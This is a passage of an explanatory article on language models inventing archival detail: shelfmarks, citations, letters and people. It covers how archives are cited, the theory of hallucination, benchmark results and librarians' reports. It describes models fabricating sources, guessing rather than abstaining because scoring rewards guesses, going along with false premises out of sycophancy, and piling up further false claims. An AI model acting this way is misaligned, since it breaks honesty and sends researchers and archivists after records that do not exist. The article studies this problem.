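# Invented archival detail from language models in historical research and teaching

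## What archival detail is and how historians cite it

Archival detail is the specific information that ties a statement about the past to a record, such as the code on a folder, the date on a letter, the name of the clerk who signed it, or the words on the page. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes produce this detail when no record exists. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns researchers in its *Important notice* on AI-generated archival references that such chatbots may give them catalogue numbers that don't match any document. The output can pass for scholarship because historical scholarship has a recognisable form that is easy to copy.

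### Sources, archives and finding aids

Historians sort their evidence into primary and secondary sources. A primary source is a record made at the time under study, or made later by an eyewitness. Letters, diaries and business ledgers are the usual examples. NYU's *Using Archives & Manuscripts*, a library guide that reprints standard professional definitions, adds oral histories, maps, blueprints and newspaper reports from the time, even though the reporter may only have spoken to witnesses. A secondary source, such as a modern history of a war, relies on primary sources or comments on them. The same work can be either, depending on the researcher's question. The Society of American Archivists gives the example of Carl Sandburg's biography of Abraham Lincoln, which is a secondary source for people who study Lincoln and a primary source for people who study Sandburg.

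The word "archives" means both a body of records and the institution that keeps it. The records are those that a person, family or organisation made or received in the course of its affairs and that somebody later judged worth keeping. Few of the people who wrote them had historians in mind; a merchant, for example, kept a ledger to track debts.

Many archives do not let readers browse the shelves. The Beinecke Library, Yale University's library for rare books and manuscripts, has closed stacks. Readers request material at least two business days before a visit, and staff fetch it. To know what to request, readers depend on a finding aid, the archive's description of a collection's contents and arrangement. According to the Society of American Archivists' *finding aid* entry, a finding aid often covers how the archive acquired the collection, who created it, what it includes, and how it is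 divided into series and folders.

*Franz R. and Kathryn M. Stenzel collection of western American art* (Smith, 2000), for example, describes about 1,300 works that a Portland doctor and his wife collected and that Beinecke received as a gift in 1997. Smith divides the works into eight series and gives box numbers for each. The watercolours of James Madison Alden, an artist with a nineteenth-century boundary survey, are in boxes 1 to 4, and the maps are in box 53. Someone interested only in maps of Oregon can order one box out of more than sixty. Smith also records that Stenzel wrote notes on the backs of the Alden pictures about where he got them, often from Alden's relatives.

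Those notes are evidence of provenance, the history of who made and held a record. The Society of American Archivists treats provenance both as a fact about an object and as a working rule that archivists keep records of different origins apart to preserve their context. If a letter about a debt is in the files of the court that tried the debtor, a historian can read it as evidence in a lawsuit and ask who put it there and why. The rule can fail, and the Society's entry quotes a 2014 study by Punzalan, who found that archivists had filed certain photographs under the collectors who donated them and so obscured the man whose work had produced them.

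### One citation, part by part

A citation lets another person find the same evidence and judge it again. Washington and Lee University Library's *Washington and Lee Special Collections Citation Information* describes the aim as letting future researchers replicate the work. Archival material needs more than an author and a title. Washington University Libraries' *Special Collections* guide calls for the item and its creator, its date, its place within the collection, the collection's name and code, and the repository. Its example is a 1945 document by the St. Louis Pan Hellenic Council, which a reader would find in series 6, sub-series 1, box 1, folder 2 of the William Sentner Papers, collection wua00370. Without the box and folder, the citation is still true, but the next reader may have to search the whole collection.

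*GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) gives a shorter citation in a picture caption: Beinecke Library, Yale, WA MSS S-4271, fol. 17r. It identifies the library, the call number of an anonymous sketchbook of 1808, and the page with a drawing of the fort at St. Joseph's.

"Beinecke Library, Yale" names the repository a reader has to write to or visit. The library's name matters because a large university may keep archives in several buildings. "WA MSS S-4271" is the archival reference, or shelfmark, which the repository uses to identify one item or file. "WA" corresponds to the Yale Collection of Western Americana, a name that also appears in the recommended citation in Yale University Library's record for the *Michael D. Heaston collection of western land and settlement manuscripts*. "MSS" is the standard abbreviation for manuscripts. "S-4271" is Yale's own number for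 this sketchbook, and a librarian can find the sketchbook from that number alone.

"Fol. 17r" then gives the page. It stands for folio 17 recto, the front of the seventeenth leaf. The back of that leaf is 17v, for verso. Scholars count leaves because many old manuscripts have no page numbers.

The leaf number can be roughly checked without seeing the sketchbook. Humphries gives its length as 84 pages. If that counts both sides of every leaf, the book has 42 leaves, and a reference to fol. 60r must be wrong. The shelfmark can't be checked this way, because you can't tell from a shelfmark what it stands for. WA MSS S-2369 follows the same pattern as the sketchbook's shelfmark but belongs to the Stenzels' research files, which are unrelated to the 1808 sketchbook. A number typed at random, such as WA MSS S-3862, would look just as plausible whether or not Yale had anything under it, and a reader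 would have to check the catalogue or ask a librarian to find out.

The citation names no artist, because the caption treats the book as anonymous. It also gives no provenance, so a reader who wants that needs the library's records or an account such as Humphries's. Humphries reports that the book spent decades in private hands until Yale bought it from an antiquarian bookseller in 2020.

### Why archives are harder to check than libraries

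A published book exists in many copies, and most recent ones carry an ISBN, a number that identifies the book in any shop or library. Journal articles usually have a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the article online. If a recent article appears in no index and its supposed journal has no record of it, a reader can be fairly confident that it does not exist.

Most items in archives are unique, so no second library can confirm that a letter exists. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist."

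Much of the material is also offline. The ICRC is sending whole series of its archives to an outside firm for scanning, including B CR 212, its files on the Spanish Civil War, and B G 069, on children. Both are due back in April 2027, and neither has a microfilm copy. The scans will not go online immediately, because the ICRC has no platform for them yet and hopes to build one within a few years. A student who receives a reference to a letter in B CR 212 this winter can confirm that the series exists, since the ICRC lists it, but cannot check whether the letter is in it until the files return.

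Even a complete finding aid may not list individual documents. According to Harvard's *An Overview of Finding Aids*, the contents list often goes down only to the box or folder. A folder labelled "Correspondence, 1863" might hold three letters or three hundred, and the label may be unreliable. Beinecke Library's *Frederick W. Beinecke collector's files* guide notes that, for one set of files, archivists took many folder titles from earlier owners and did not check all of them against the contents.

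GVSU's *Parts of a Finding Aid* explains that an archive assigns its own identifiers. No worldwide register links them. Practice can vary by repository, and Yale Library allows local decisions on whether to catalogue manuscripts singly or as a collection and whether to write a finding aid at all. Identifiers also change. The collector's files at Beinecke once had the call number "Uncat WA MS 255", so a citation from that time would have been correct but would confuse a reader now.

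A search for an archival reference can fail even when the document exists. The item may sit in an undescribed box or be away for scanning, or the archive may have renumbered it. A careful researcher who cannot find a document will therefore often, and reasonably, assume that it exists and keep looking, even when the reference is invented.

### What a language model is, and what a search changes

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. During training it picks up patterns such as grammar, facts that many documents repeat, and the format of footnotes. When it answers from training alone, it composes the answer from these patterns rather than rereading the training texts, which it does not store as a set of files.

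*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example relevant to historians. In May 2025, the researchers asked three widely used models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web. Each gave a different title, year and university (Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT). All the titles and years were wrong, though each title was believable for a computer science dissertation.

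A model with a search tool can instead send out a query, open the results, and write its answer with their text available. *SlimSearcher* (2026), a study of AI agents for web research, includes a trace of one such run. (An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps, such as searching, opening pages and comparing documents.) The agent was given a puzzle that depended on footnote 397 of a 2014 dissertation by Federico Lauria. It searched for the dissertation, downloaded the PDF, looked for "397" in its text, found a reference to Hobbes's *Leviathan*, and checked the result before going on. Anyone who doubts the answer can open the same PDF and read the footnote, whereas the three wrong titles gave readers no document to check.

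A historian can also skip the search and give the model the documents directly. Willison (2025) stresses this distinction in defending a historian's experiments with AI. The historian had given the model original sources to work on, but some critics assumed he was relying on what it had learned in training. In many disputes about whether these systems are good at history, people confuse the two. Users may confuse them as well, since a chatbot can search for one question and answer the next from training, in the same confident prose. Systems that search can still make errors, and Kalai and colleagues apply their analysis of why models err to them as well as to systems that do not search.

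### Hallucination, four kinds of error, and forgery

This failure is commonly called hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods that a model produces, and note that these only slightly resemble human hallucinations. They also mention another definition, which covers any output not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt. Historical work needs both definitions, so a hallucination here is output that reads as fact but is false or has no source. If a model gives a frontier fort's garrison as forty men with no document behind the figure, a historian cannot use it even if it happens to be correct, because there is no source to check.

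Invented archival detail includes four kinds of error, and one real letter can illustrate them all. The papers that Smith describes include a letter from the painter Eastman Johnson to his fellow artist Jervis McEntee, dated 5 July 1863, two days after the battle of Gettysburg ended. It begins "I am going down to Gettysburg tomorrow night", and Johnson invites McEntee to come and sketch the battlefield. The errors that follow are hypothetical.

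A model might cite a source that does not exist. For example, it might give a box and folder number for a second letter from Johnson, written a week later and describing the dead horses on the field.

A language model might misattribute a real source. It could credit the letter of 5 July to Worthington Whittredge, another painter whose letters to McEntee are in the same collection, or give the wrong year. A check would confirm that the letter exists, but the reader would have to open it to see who signed it.

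A quotation can also have the right source and author but the wrong words. "Tomorrow night" may become "tonight", or a sentence about the smell of the field may be added before the signature. This can happen when a model transcribes handwriting. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber* reports a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, on eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English handwriting. The model got 11 percent of the words wrong, and 4 percent significantly wrong. A reader can catch such changes only by comparing the quotation with the original page.

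The remaining kind is an invented person or event. Here the model adds a third painter to the trip, with a name, a birthplace and a short career, but no such man ever lived. This can be the hardest error to expose, because no single catalogue lists everyone who has existed, and a real but minor painter may not appear in any exhibition list.

In practice the kinds overlap. A model that invents a painter may well also invent a letter as evidence that he existed. A false quotation from a real person counts as altered words if it is based on a genuine document, and otherwise as a source that does not exist.

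Invented archival detail is not forgery in the ordinary sense. A forger means to deceive and usually makes a physical object, such as a letter on old paper or a deed with a false seal. Experts can examine the ink and handwriting. They can also trace the object's provenance, which is particularly valuable for authentication according to museum-digital, an online platform for museum collections. A letter dated 1863 with no recorded owner before 1990 invites suspicion. A hallucinated letter has no ink to test or ownership history to trace, so investigating it means searching for a document that never existed.

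Invented detail also arises for a different reason than a forgery, which is meant to make people believe in one particular false document. Kalai and colleagues compare a hallucinating model to a student who bluffs in a written exam because a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a mark.

Fabrication, a broader term than forgery, means presenting nonexistent evidence as real, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Historians do go beyond what their documents state, but in legitimate reconstruction they base their inferences on evidence and label them as inferences. A scholar who copies a hallucinated shelfmark into a footnote has done neither and has fabricated evidence, though in good faith. Someone who uses a model to compose a letter from Johnson and then offers it to a dealer as genuine is a forger.

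## Why language models supply detail they do not have

A language model that invents a shelfmark usually gets the form right. It can learn a prefix such as Yale's "WA MSS S-", which recurs in catalogues and footnotes, but it cannot derive the digits that follow. If it did not learn the number for that particular manuscript in training, it could say that it does not know, and research on hallucination tries to explain why it so often gives a number anyway.

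### Facts with a single mention

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the result is called a "base model". In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

The best-known theory of hallucination starts with the base model. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well should produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if all its training data is true (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, 2023). Kalai and colleagues extended the proof in 2025 to cover questions and "I don't know" answers, and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

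The minimum depends on how many facts the training text mentions only once. Suppose the text gives shelfmarks 1,000 times, and 300 of these are the only mention of their manuscript. Someone then asks the model for the shelfmark of another manuscript, picked in the same way as the ones in the text. Alan Turing's estimate of the chance that the text never mentioned this manuscript is the share of single mentions, here 300 in 1,000, or 30%. Similarly, if 30% of the footnotes in a set cite a manuscript that no other footnote cites, the next footnote has roughly a 30% chance of citing a new one.

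The model has no number to recall for those manuscripts. If it gives one anyway, and thousands of numbers are possible, it will almost always be wrong. A base model should therefore get about 30% of such questions wrong, or more if it did not retain some of the numbers it saw. The single mentions serve only to estimate how much is missing, and the model may get many of those 300 right.

The full statement in Kalai and colleagues has some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

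error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of single mentions, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model's probabilities match reality, as when it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance.

The corrections are large for small collections. With N at 1,000, the third term alone is about 2.4, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound and the 30% above is only an illustration. With 100 million mentions and the same share of single mentions, that term shrinks to about 0.015. If each manuscript has 9,999 possible wrong numbers and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is then about 28.5%. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can come close to this bound, so it is fairly tight.

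The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, which favors the model. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, with one way to write it. Real shelfmarks are slightly less random, since an archive may number a collection in sequence. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that one form of the 2023 bound no longer sets a meaningful limit once the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out.

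Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice. Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, but post-training may not preserve this. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. The theorem does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and that later training can teach a model to abstain.

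The theorem fits archival facts fairly well. Kalai and colleagues name obituaries and town meeting notes as places where a fact may appear just once, whereas country capitals appear everywhere and models rarely get them wrong. Few published books and articles should appear only once, because authors list them on web pages and CVs and other authors cite them, so the theorem fits them poorly. Models still invent references to books and articles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

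### An encyclopedia written from memory

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how models do as subjects become more obscure. Saeed and Razniewski had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without any search. Each model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects linked from it, and then about the subjects linked from those articles. Another model broke a sample of the articles into single claims and compared each claim with Wikipedia or material from 133 selected websites.

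In a random sample of articles by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. The companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), covers 20,092 claims in all and breaks the results down by distance from Bush. Support fell from 94% one link away to 56% six links away, while the contradicted share stayed at 2% or less.

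Saeed and Razniewski describe the main failure as "silence, not error". That description is too lenient, at least for a historian's purposes. An invented letter by an obscure person would count as unsettled, because no encyclopedia would say that the letter does not exist. They acknowledge in their abstract that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination. Not all the unsettled claims are false, however. For an article on an academic conference, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims, and the selected websites supported five more.

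LLMpedia's article *International Committee of the Red Cross archives* says the holdings include photographs of the response to "the Lisbon earthquake". The disaster usually known by that name happened in 1755, before photography and 108 years before the date the article gives for the founding of the archives. Most of the article is vaguer. It lists wars, treaties and partner institutions that one would associate with a humanitarian archive, and it gives no series or file number that a reader could check.

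### Why a guess pays

Post-training reduces hallucination but has not eliminated it. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Most of these benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guessed shelfmark with one chance in 10,000 of being right has a slightly higher expected score than a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining.

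The old remedy, used in some school exams, is to take points off for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a blank scores 0, then guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. When t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, an error that does not appear in the *Nature* version.) If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it should leave a blank. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so it should answer.

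Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple safeguard affects a model's score under the usual scoring. They gave four models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard on, the model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below were calculated by subtracting the paper's published scores, so they may be off by a point.

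| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

A historian would probably accept the safeguard, since it lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points but its error rate by 30. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, however, all four models score lower with it.

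Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in benchmark questions so that a model can adjust. This helped somewhat. On a scale where an error cancels out a correct answer, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

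The experiment shows that a useful safeguard can look bad under ordinary scoring. It doesn't show that any company has rejected a safeguard for that reason, and nobody has measured how much of the remaining hallucination comes from leaderboards. Some leaderboards have begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, now gives 5% of the weight in its main index to avoiding hallucination and 10% to accuracy on the same questions.

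### A familiar name and a missing fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for the point inside a model where abstention fails. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that newer ones have since replaced. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and changed some of them to see the effect on its answers.

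This model declines to answer questions by default. One group of features, active unless suppressed, leads it to reply that it can't answer. Another group responds to familiar people and things and suppresses the first. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the refusal and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the model declined to answer. They then activated the familiarity features artificially, and the model named a sport for Batkin too.

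The same error can occur without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall his papers.

The risk of invention may therefore depend on more than how rare a fact is, and may be highest when a question asks for a little-known fact about a well-known person. A model might invent more when asked for Eastman Johnson's letters than when asked for the letters of a clerk whom no book mentions. That is a guess, because Lindsey and colleagues did not test archival questions, and other models may work differently. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is accurate, so the model may often have the information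 it needs to abstain.

### Questions that assume a record exists

The wording of a question can also lead a model to invent an answer. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the letters. The question presupposes that the letters have a meaning, and "What is in file B G 069?" makes the same kind of assumption about a file.

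Language models sometimes invent an answer even when they are allowed to decline. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical example of the problem. One prompt asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The researchers meant the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, but the prompt did not name it. The model instead made up a disaster in which a dam on the "Nyadverka River" burst on 24 August and killed hundreds of people. The prompt supplied a country, a year and a type of event, and the model filled in the rest in the tone of a museum label.

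Post-training may make language models less likely to challenge false premises in a user's request. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* describes how training on human feedback produces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. A request for "the second letter" implies that one exists, and a sycophantic model is less likely to question that.

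Ortu and colleagues tested how models respond when a user openly asks for revisionist history. They asked five mid-sized models to write about 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries in eleven formats, such as a book chapter or a newspaper article. With neutral requests, between 11% and 32% of the responses, depending on the model, failed to side with the accepted account. When the request told the model to adopt a revisionist version, the range was 81% to 97%. A response also failed if it left out the central facts or treated both versions as equally valid, so these figures are not rates of invention. AI models judged the responses, no professional historians helped compile the events, and the models tested are well behind current ones.

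Follow-up questions can lead a chatbot to add more invented detail. It bases each reply on the earlier conversation, including its own mistakes. If it has already invented a letter and the user asks who received it, the most natural continuation is a name. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that models justified a wrong answer with further false claims, many of which they could recognise as false when asked about them separately. GPT-4 identified 87% of its own mistakes this way. A historian who doubts a reference may therefore learn more by asking about it in a new conversation than by pressing for details in the old one. Even so, agreement between the two conversations doesn't prove that the document exists.

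### How often current models guess

Hallucination rates vary widely between models, and the lowest rates have fallen quickly. The most current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, explains that the test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to get right, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. If a model fails to get 20 of 100 questions right, answering five wrongly and abstaining on 15, its rate is 25%.

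In June 2026 the blog listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. At one point earlier in the year, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's own board was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. On the company's latest board, two Gemini 4 models are at 4%. Some of the change may come from the questions, since the company has removed easy ones and corrected others.

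Knowing a lot and declining questions one cannot answer are separate abilities. GPT-5.5 led the earlier board for accuracy, answering 57% of questions correctly. If its hallucination rate of 86% applies to the same settings, it answered about 37 questions in 100 wrongly and declined only about six. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the latest board for accuracy at 79%, but it is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B ranks third on that measure, at 8%. It is a very small model that probably knows little, but it evidently declines most questions it cannot answer.

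None of these questions requires a box and folder number from a partly described collection. A model that reliably declines to answer general-knowledge questions when it lacks the information may do so less reliably for archival ones. Benchmarks built for history come somewhat closer. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most demanding one, based on the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations and 10,891 marking criteria. The questions variously require a model to explain a term, describe an institution, argue from evidence or write an examination essay in period style.

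Gao and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2025. Qwen3-235B scored highest on the tasks other than the essay, with 28 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning 14, and Llama 4 Scout 3. Essay scores were much higher, reaching 87. Models are good at reproducing a form with strict rules, and they do roughly the same with shelfmarks.

The low scores mostly reflect missing content. Qwen3-235B met about a quarter of the criteria for organising facts, but each type of penalty, including those for errors and hallucinations, applied to it at most 4% of the time. The models were weakest at reconciling conflicting views and records, where the best model met 23% of the criteria. Gao and colleagues also gave questions to about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning and the essay, but on terms and facts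 they fell far behind historians who had access to books.

These scores have several limitations. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, also marked the answers, and its marks correlated with those of historians at 0.77, which is decent but not close agreement. The scores also depended on the prompt, with Kimi K2 rising from 23 to 36 when the instructions changed. Although historians wrote the benchmark, a sample question in the paper misdates the forty-sixth year of the Qianlong emperor to 1749 instead of 1781. The newest models of 2026 have not been tested on this benchmark, so the scores describe systems about a year old.

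### Can a model say that there is no record?

Language models can decline to answer when they lack information. In its notice to researchers, the ICRC goes beyond warning about false catalogue numbers and says that AI systems cannot indicate that no information exists, and will invent details instead. Archivists who regularly handle requests for nonexistent files have good reason to believe this, but it is wrong as a general statement. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the SimpleQA questions unanswered without any special instruction, and Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to say what sport Michael Batkin plays. The Gemini 4 models at the top of the latest leaderboard abstain on nearly every question they can't answer correctly. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

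The ICRC is right about a narrower point, which is that a model answering from training alone cannot establish that a document does not exist. It can report that it has no information about the document, but its training text leaves out most of what archives hold, and it cannot check the archives. A model with a search tool can check some sources, but the search can miss a document that exists. If a student asks for a particular letter in B CR 212, the Spanish Civil War files now away for scanning, a good answer would be that the model has no information about such a letter and that the student should ask the ICRC's archivists. An answer that the series contains no such letter would go beyond the evidence, just as an invented file number would.

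## Invented references to archives, books and articles

Archivists and librarians usually encounter invented references when someone asks them for the source. Their reports describe these requests and the work they create, but controlled studies are better for estimating how often models invent references.

### Requests for records that do not exist

Vergano reported on the ICRC's notice to researchers in *Scientific American* on 8 December 2025. The ICRC warns of false catalogue numbers, invented descriptions of documents, and platforms that have never existed. Vergano names two such inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Both sound like things the Red Cross might run. The ICRC does publish the *International Review of the Red Cross*, and a student could easily take the invented journal for a sister publication. An invented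 repository may waste even more time than an invented file number, because the student may believe the document is online and keep looking for the right site.

Parts of the notice are out of date. It lists Bard alongside Gemini, although Google had renamed Bard as Gemini in early 2024. It also says that chatbots do not conduct research or verify sources, which is not true of those that can search.

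The ICRC also assures readers that it is not necessarily withholding information if they cannot find a reference. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or, increasingly, a chatbot may have made the reference up. The ICRC probably included this assurance because some readers suspected it of hiding files. The suspicion is understandable, since many archives do close recent or sensitive records. A reader who is told "we have no such file" cannot tell whether the file never existed or the archive is withholding it, and a precise-looking file number makes withholding seem more likely.

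According to Vergano, the Library of Virginia, the state's library and archives, estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it now receives by email, and that some of these cite published works or unique primary sources that do not exist. The share of questions with false references must be lower than 15%, since someone may use ChatGPT to write a good question about a real deed.

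Vergano does not explain how the library reached its estimate. If staff judged by the style of the emails, the estimate could be far off. In the Canadian Historical Association's *Myths About AI and the History Classroom*, the historian Mark Humphries reports that teachers recognise AI writing only about half to two-thirds of the time. The library's estimate is also a year old, comes from one library, and covers only email.

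Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, told the public broadcaster WKAR that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that a citation somebody sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. She no longer can, and false citations have become harder to spot. She cannot prove that an article does not exist, so she can only tell the patron, "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it" (*Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, WKAR, 2026).

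That is an honest answer, but it may not persuade someone who already trusts the chatbot, because the librarian can offer only a failed search against the chatbot's full citation. Marcyk notices that some patrons now arrive with an answer in mind and want help verifying it.

Neither library reports the hours or money spent on these requests. Because an invented letter can't be found, the search ends only when staff decide to stop, and before that they may have to try older call numbers, neighbouring folders and other repositories. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources first and to disclose any that came from AI. Sarah Falls, who runs its services for researchers, told Vergano that the library will probably also limit the time it spends on verification. Such a limit could hurt people looking for real but badly described records, because their requests can at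 first look much like requests for invented ones.

### How often models invent references

In an essay for the Canadian Historical Association, the historian Humphries describes how the problem began to shrink. In the winter of 2022, when someone requested a list of 20 peer-reviewed works about Canada in the First World War, ChatGPT's free version would name only four or five real ones and make up the rest. By early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and OpenAI's o1 routinely gave 20 real ones, formatted in Chicago style. These are one teacher's impressions, and newer models have long since replaced the ones he describes. The subject is also easy, because historians have written about it for a century and cite many of the same books.

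Walters and Wilder made the first systematic count of invented citations in 2023. They had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines and then tried to find every work it cited. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises the results. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%. Among the real citations, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. That left about 26% of all GPT-3.5's citations and 62% of GPT-4's that were real and free of such errors. The invented citations always combined a real journal with an article title that did not exist, so a reader who checked only the journal would have accepted all of them.

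Several later studies cover newer models. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports separately on the five models in its sample that came out this year. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases.

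| Study | Models | What the researchers counted | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Citations in short literature reviews | 55% and 18% |
| *GhostCite* | 13 models | Citations | 14% to 95% |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Ten models | Citations | 11% to 57% |
| *Biomedical Reference Generation* | Five models released in 2026 | Responses to requests for a biomedical reference | 35% |
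| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* | Systems with web search | Web addresses in citations | 3% to 13% |
| Princeton CITP | GPT-5.1, free version | Citations in legal drafts | 7% |

The rows do not show a trend, because the studies differ in subject and in what they count. The choice of model matters a great deal. In *GhostCite*, DeepSeek did best and Tencent's Hunyuan did worst. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, but it also gave far fewer citations than most of the other models, so it may have left out more of the doubtful ones. Progress has not been steady. Princeton CITP found that GPT-5.1 invented significantly more citations than some earlier models.

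What the user asks for also affects how often references are wrong. *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors* (Petrova, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4o in which errors became more common on less familiar subjects. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write 36 academic documents and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. The sample is small, but students often work under such requirements. If an essay must cite ten scholarly sources and the model can supply only six real ones, it may invent the other four.

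None of these studies focuses on history or tests archival references. Their rates are for references to published works, which should be easier for models to get right than archival ones.

Web search does not always help. *GhostCite* found no consistent effect from turning it on, and the 3% to 13% rates of false web addresses in the table come from systems that could search. But the newest results from good search tools are much better. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five such tools to find every peer-reviewed article that uses the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. Schultz and others had already compiled 102 such articles by hand. In July and August 2026 the tools, all on paid plans, named 120 articles, counting repeats, and all of them were on the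 list.

The five tools did miss real articles, together finding 57 of the 102. They found just 2 of the 11 articles published in the journal *Weather* before about 2005, which are available only as scanned images whose text the tools could not search. When the researchers logged in through a university library to get subscription access, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Historians would often run into the same obstacles, since so much of their material is old, scanned or offline. Overlooked sources may now be a bigger problem than invented ones for someone with a good search tool.

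### "A thing of the past"?

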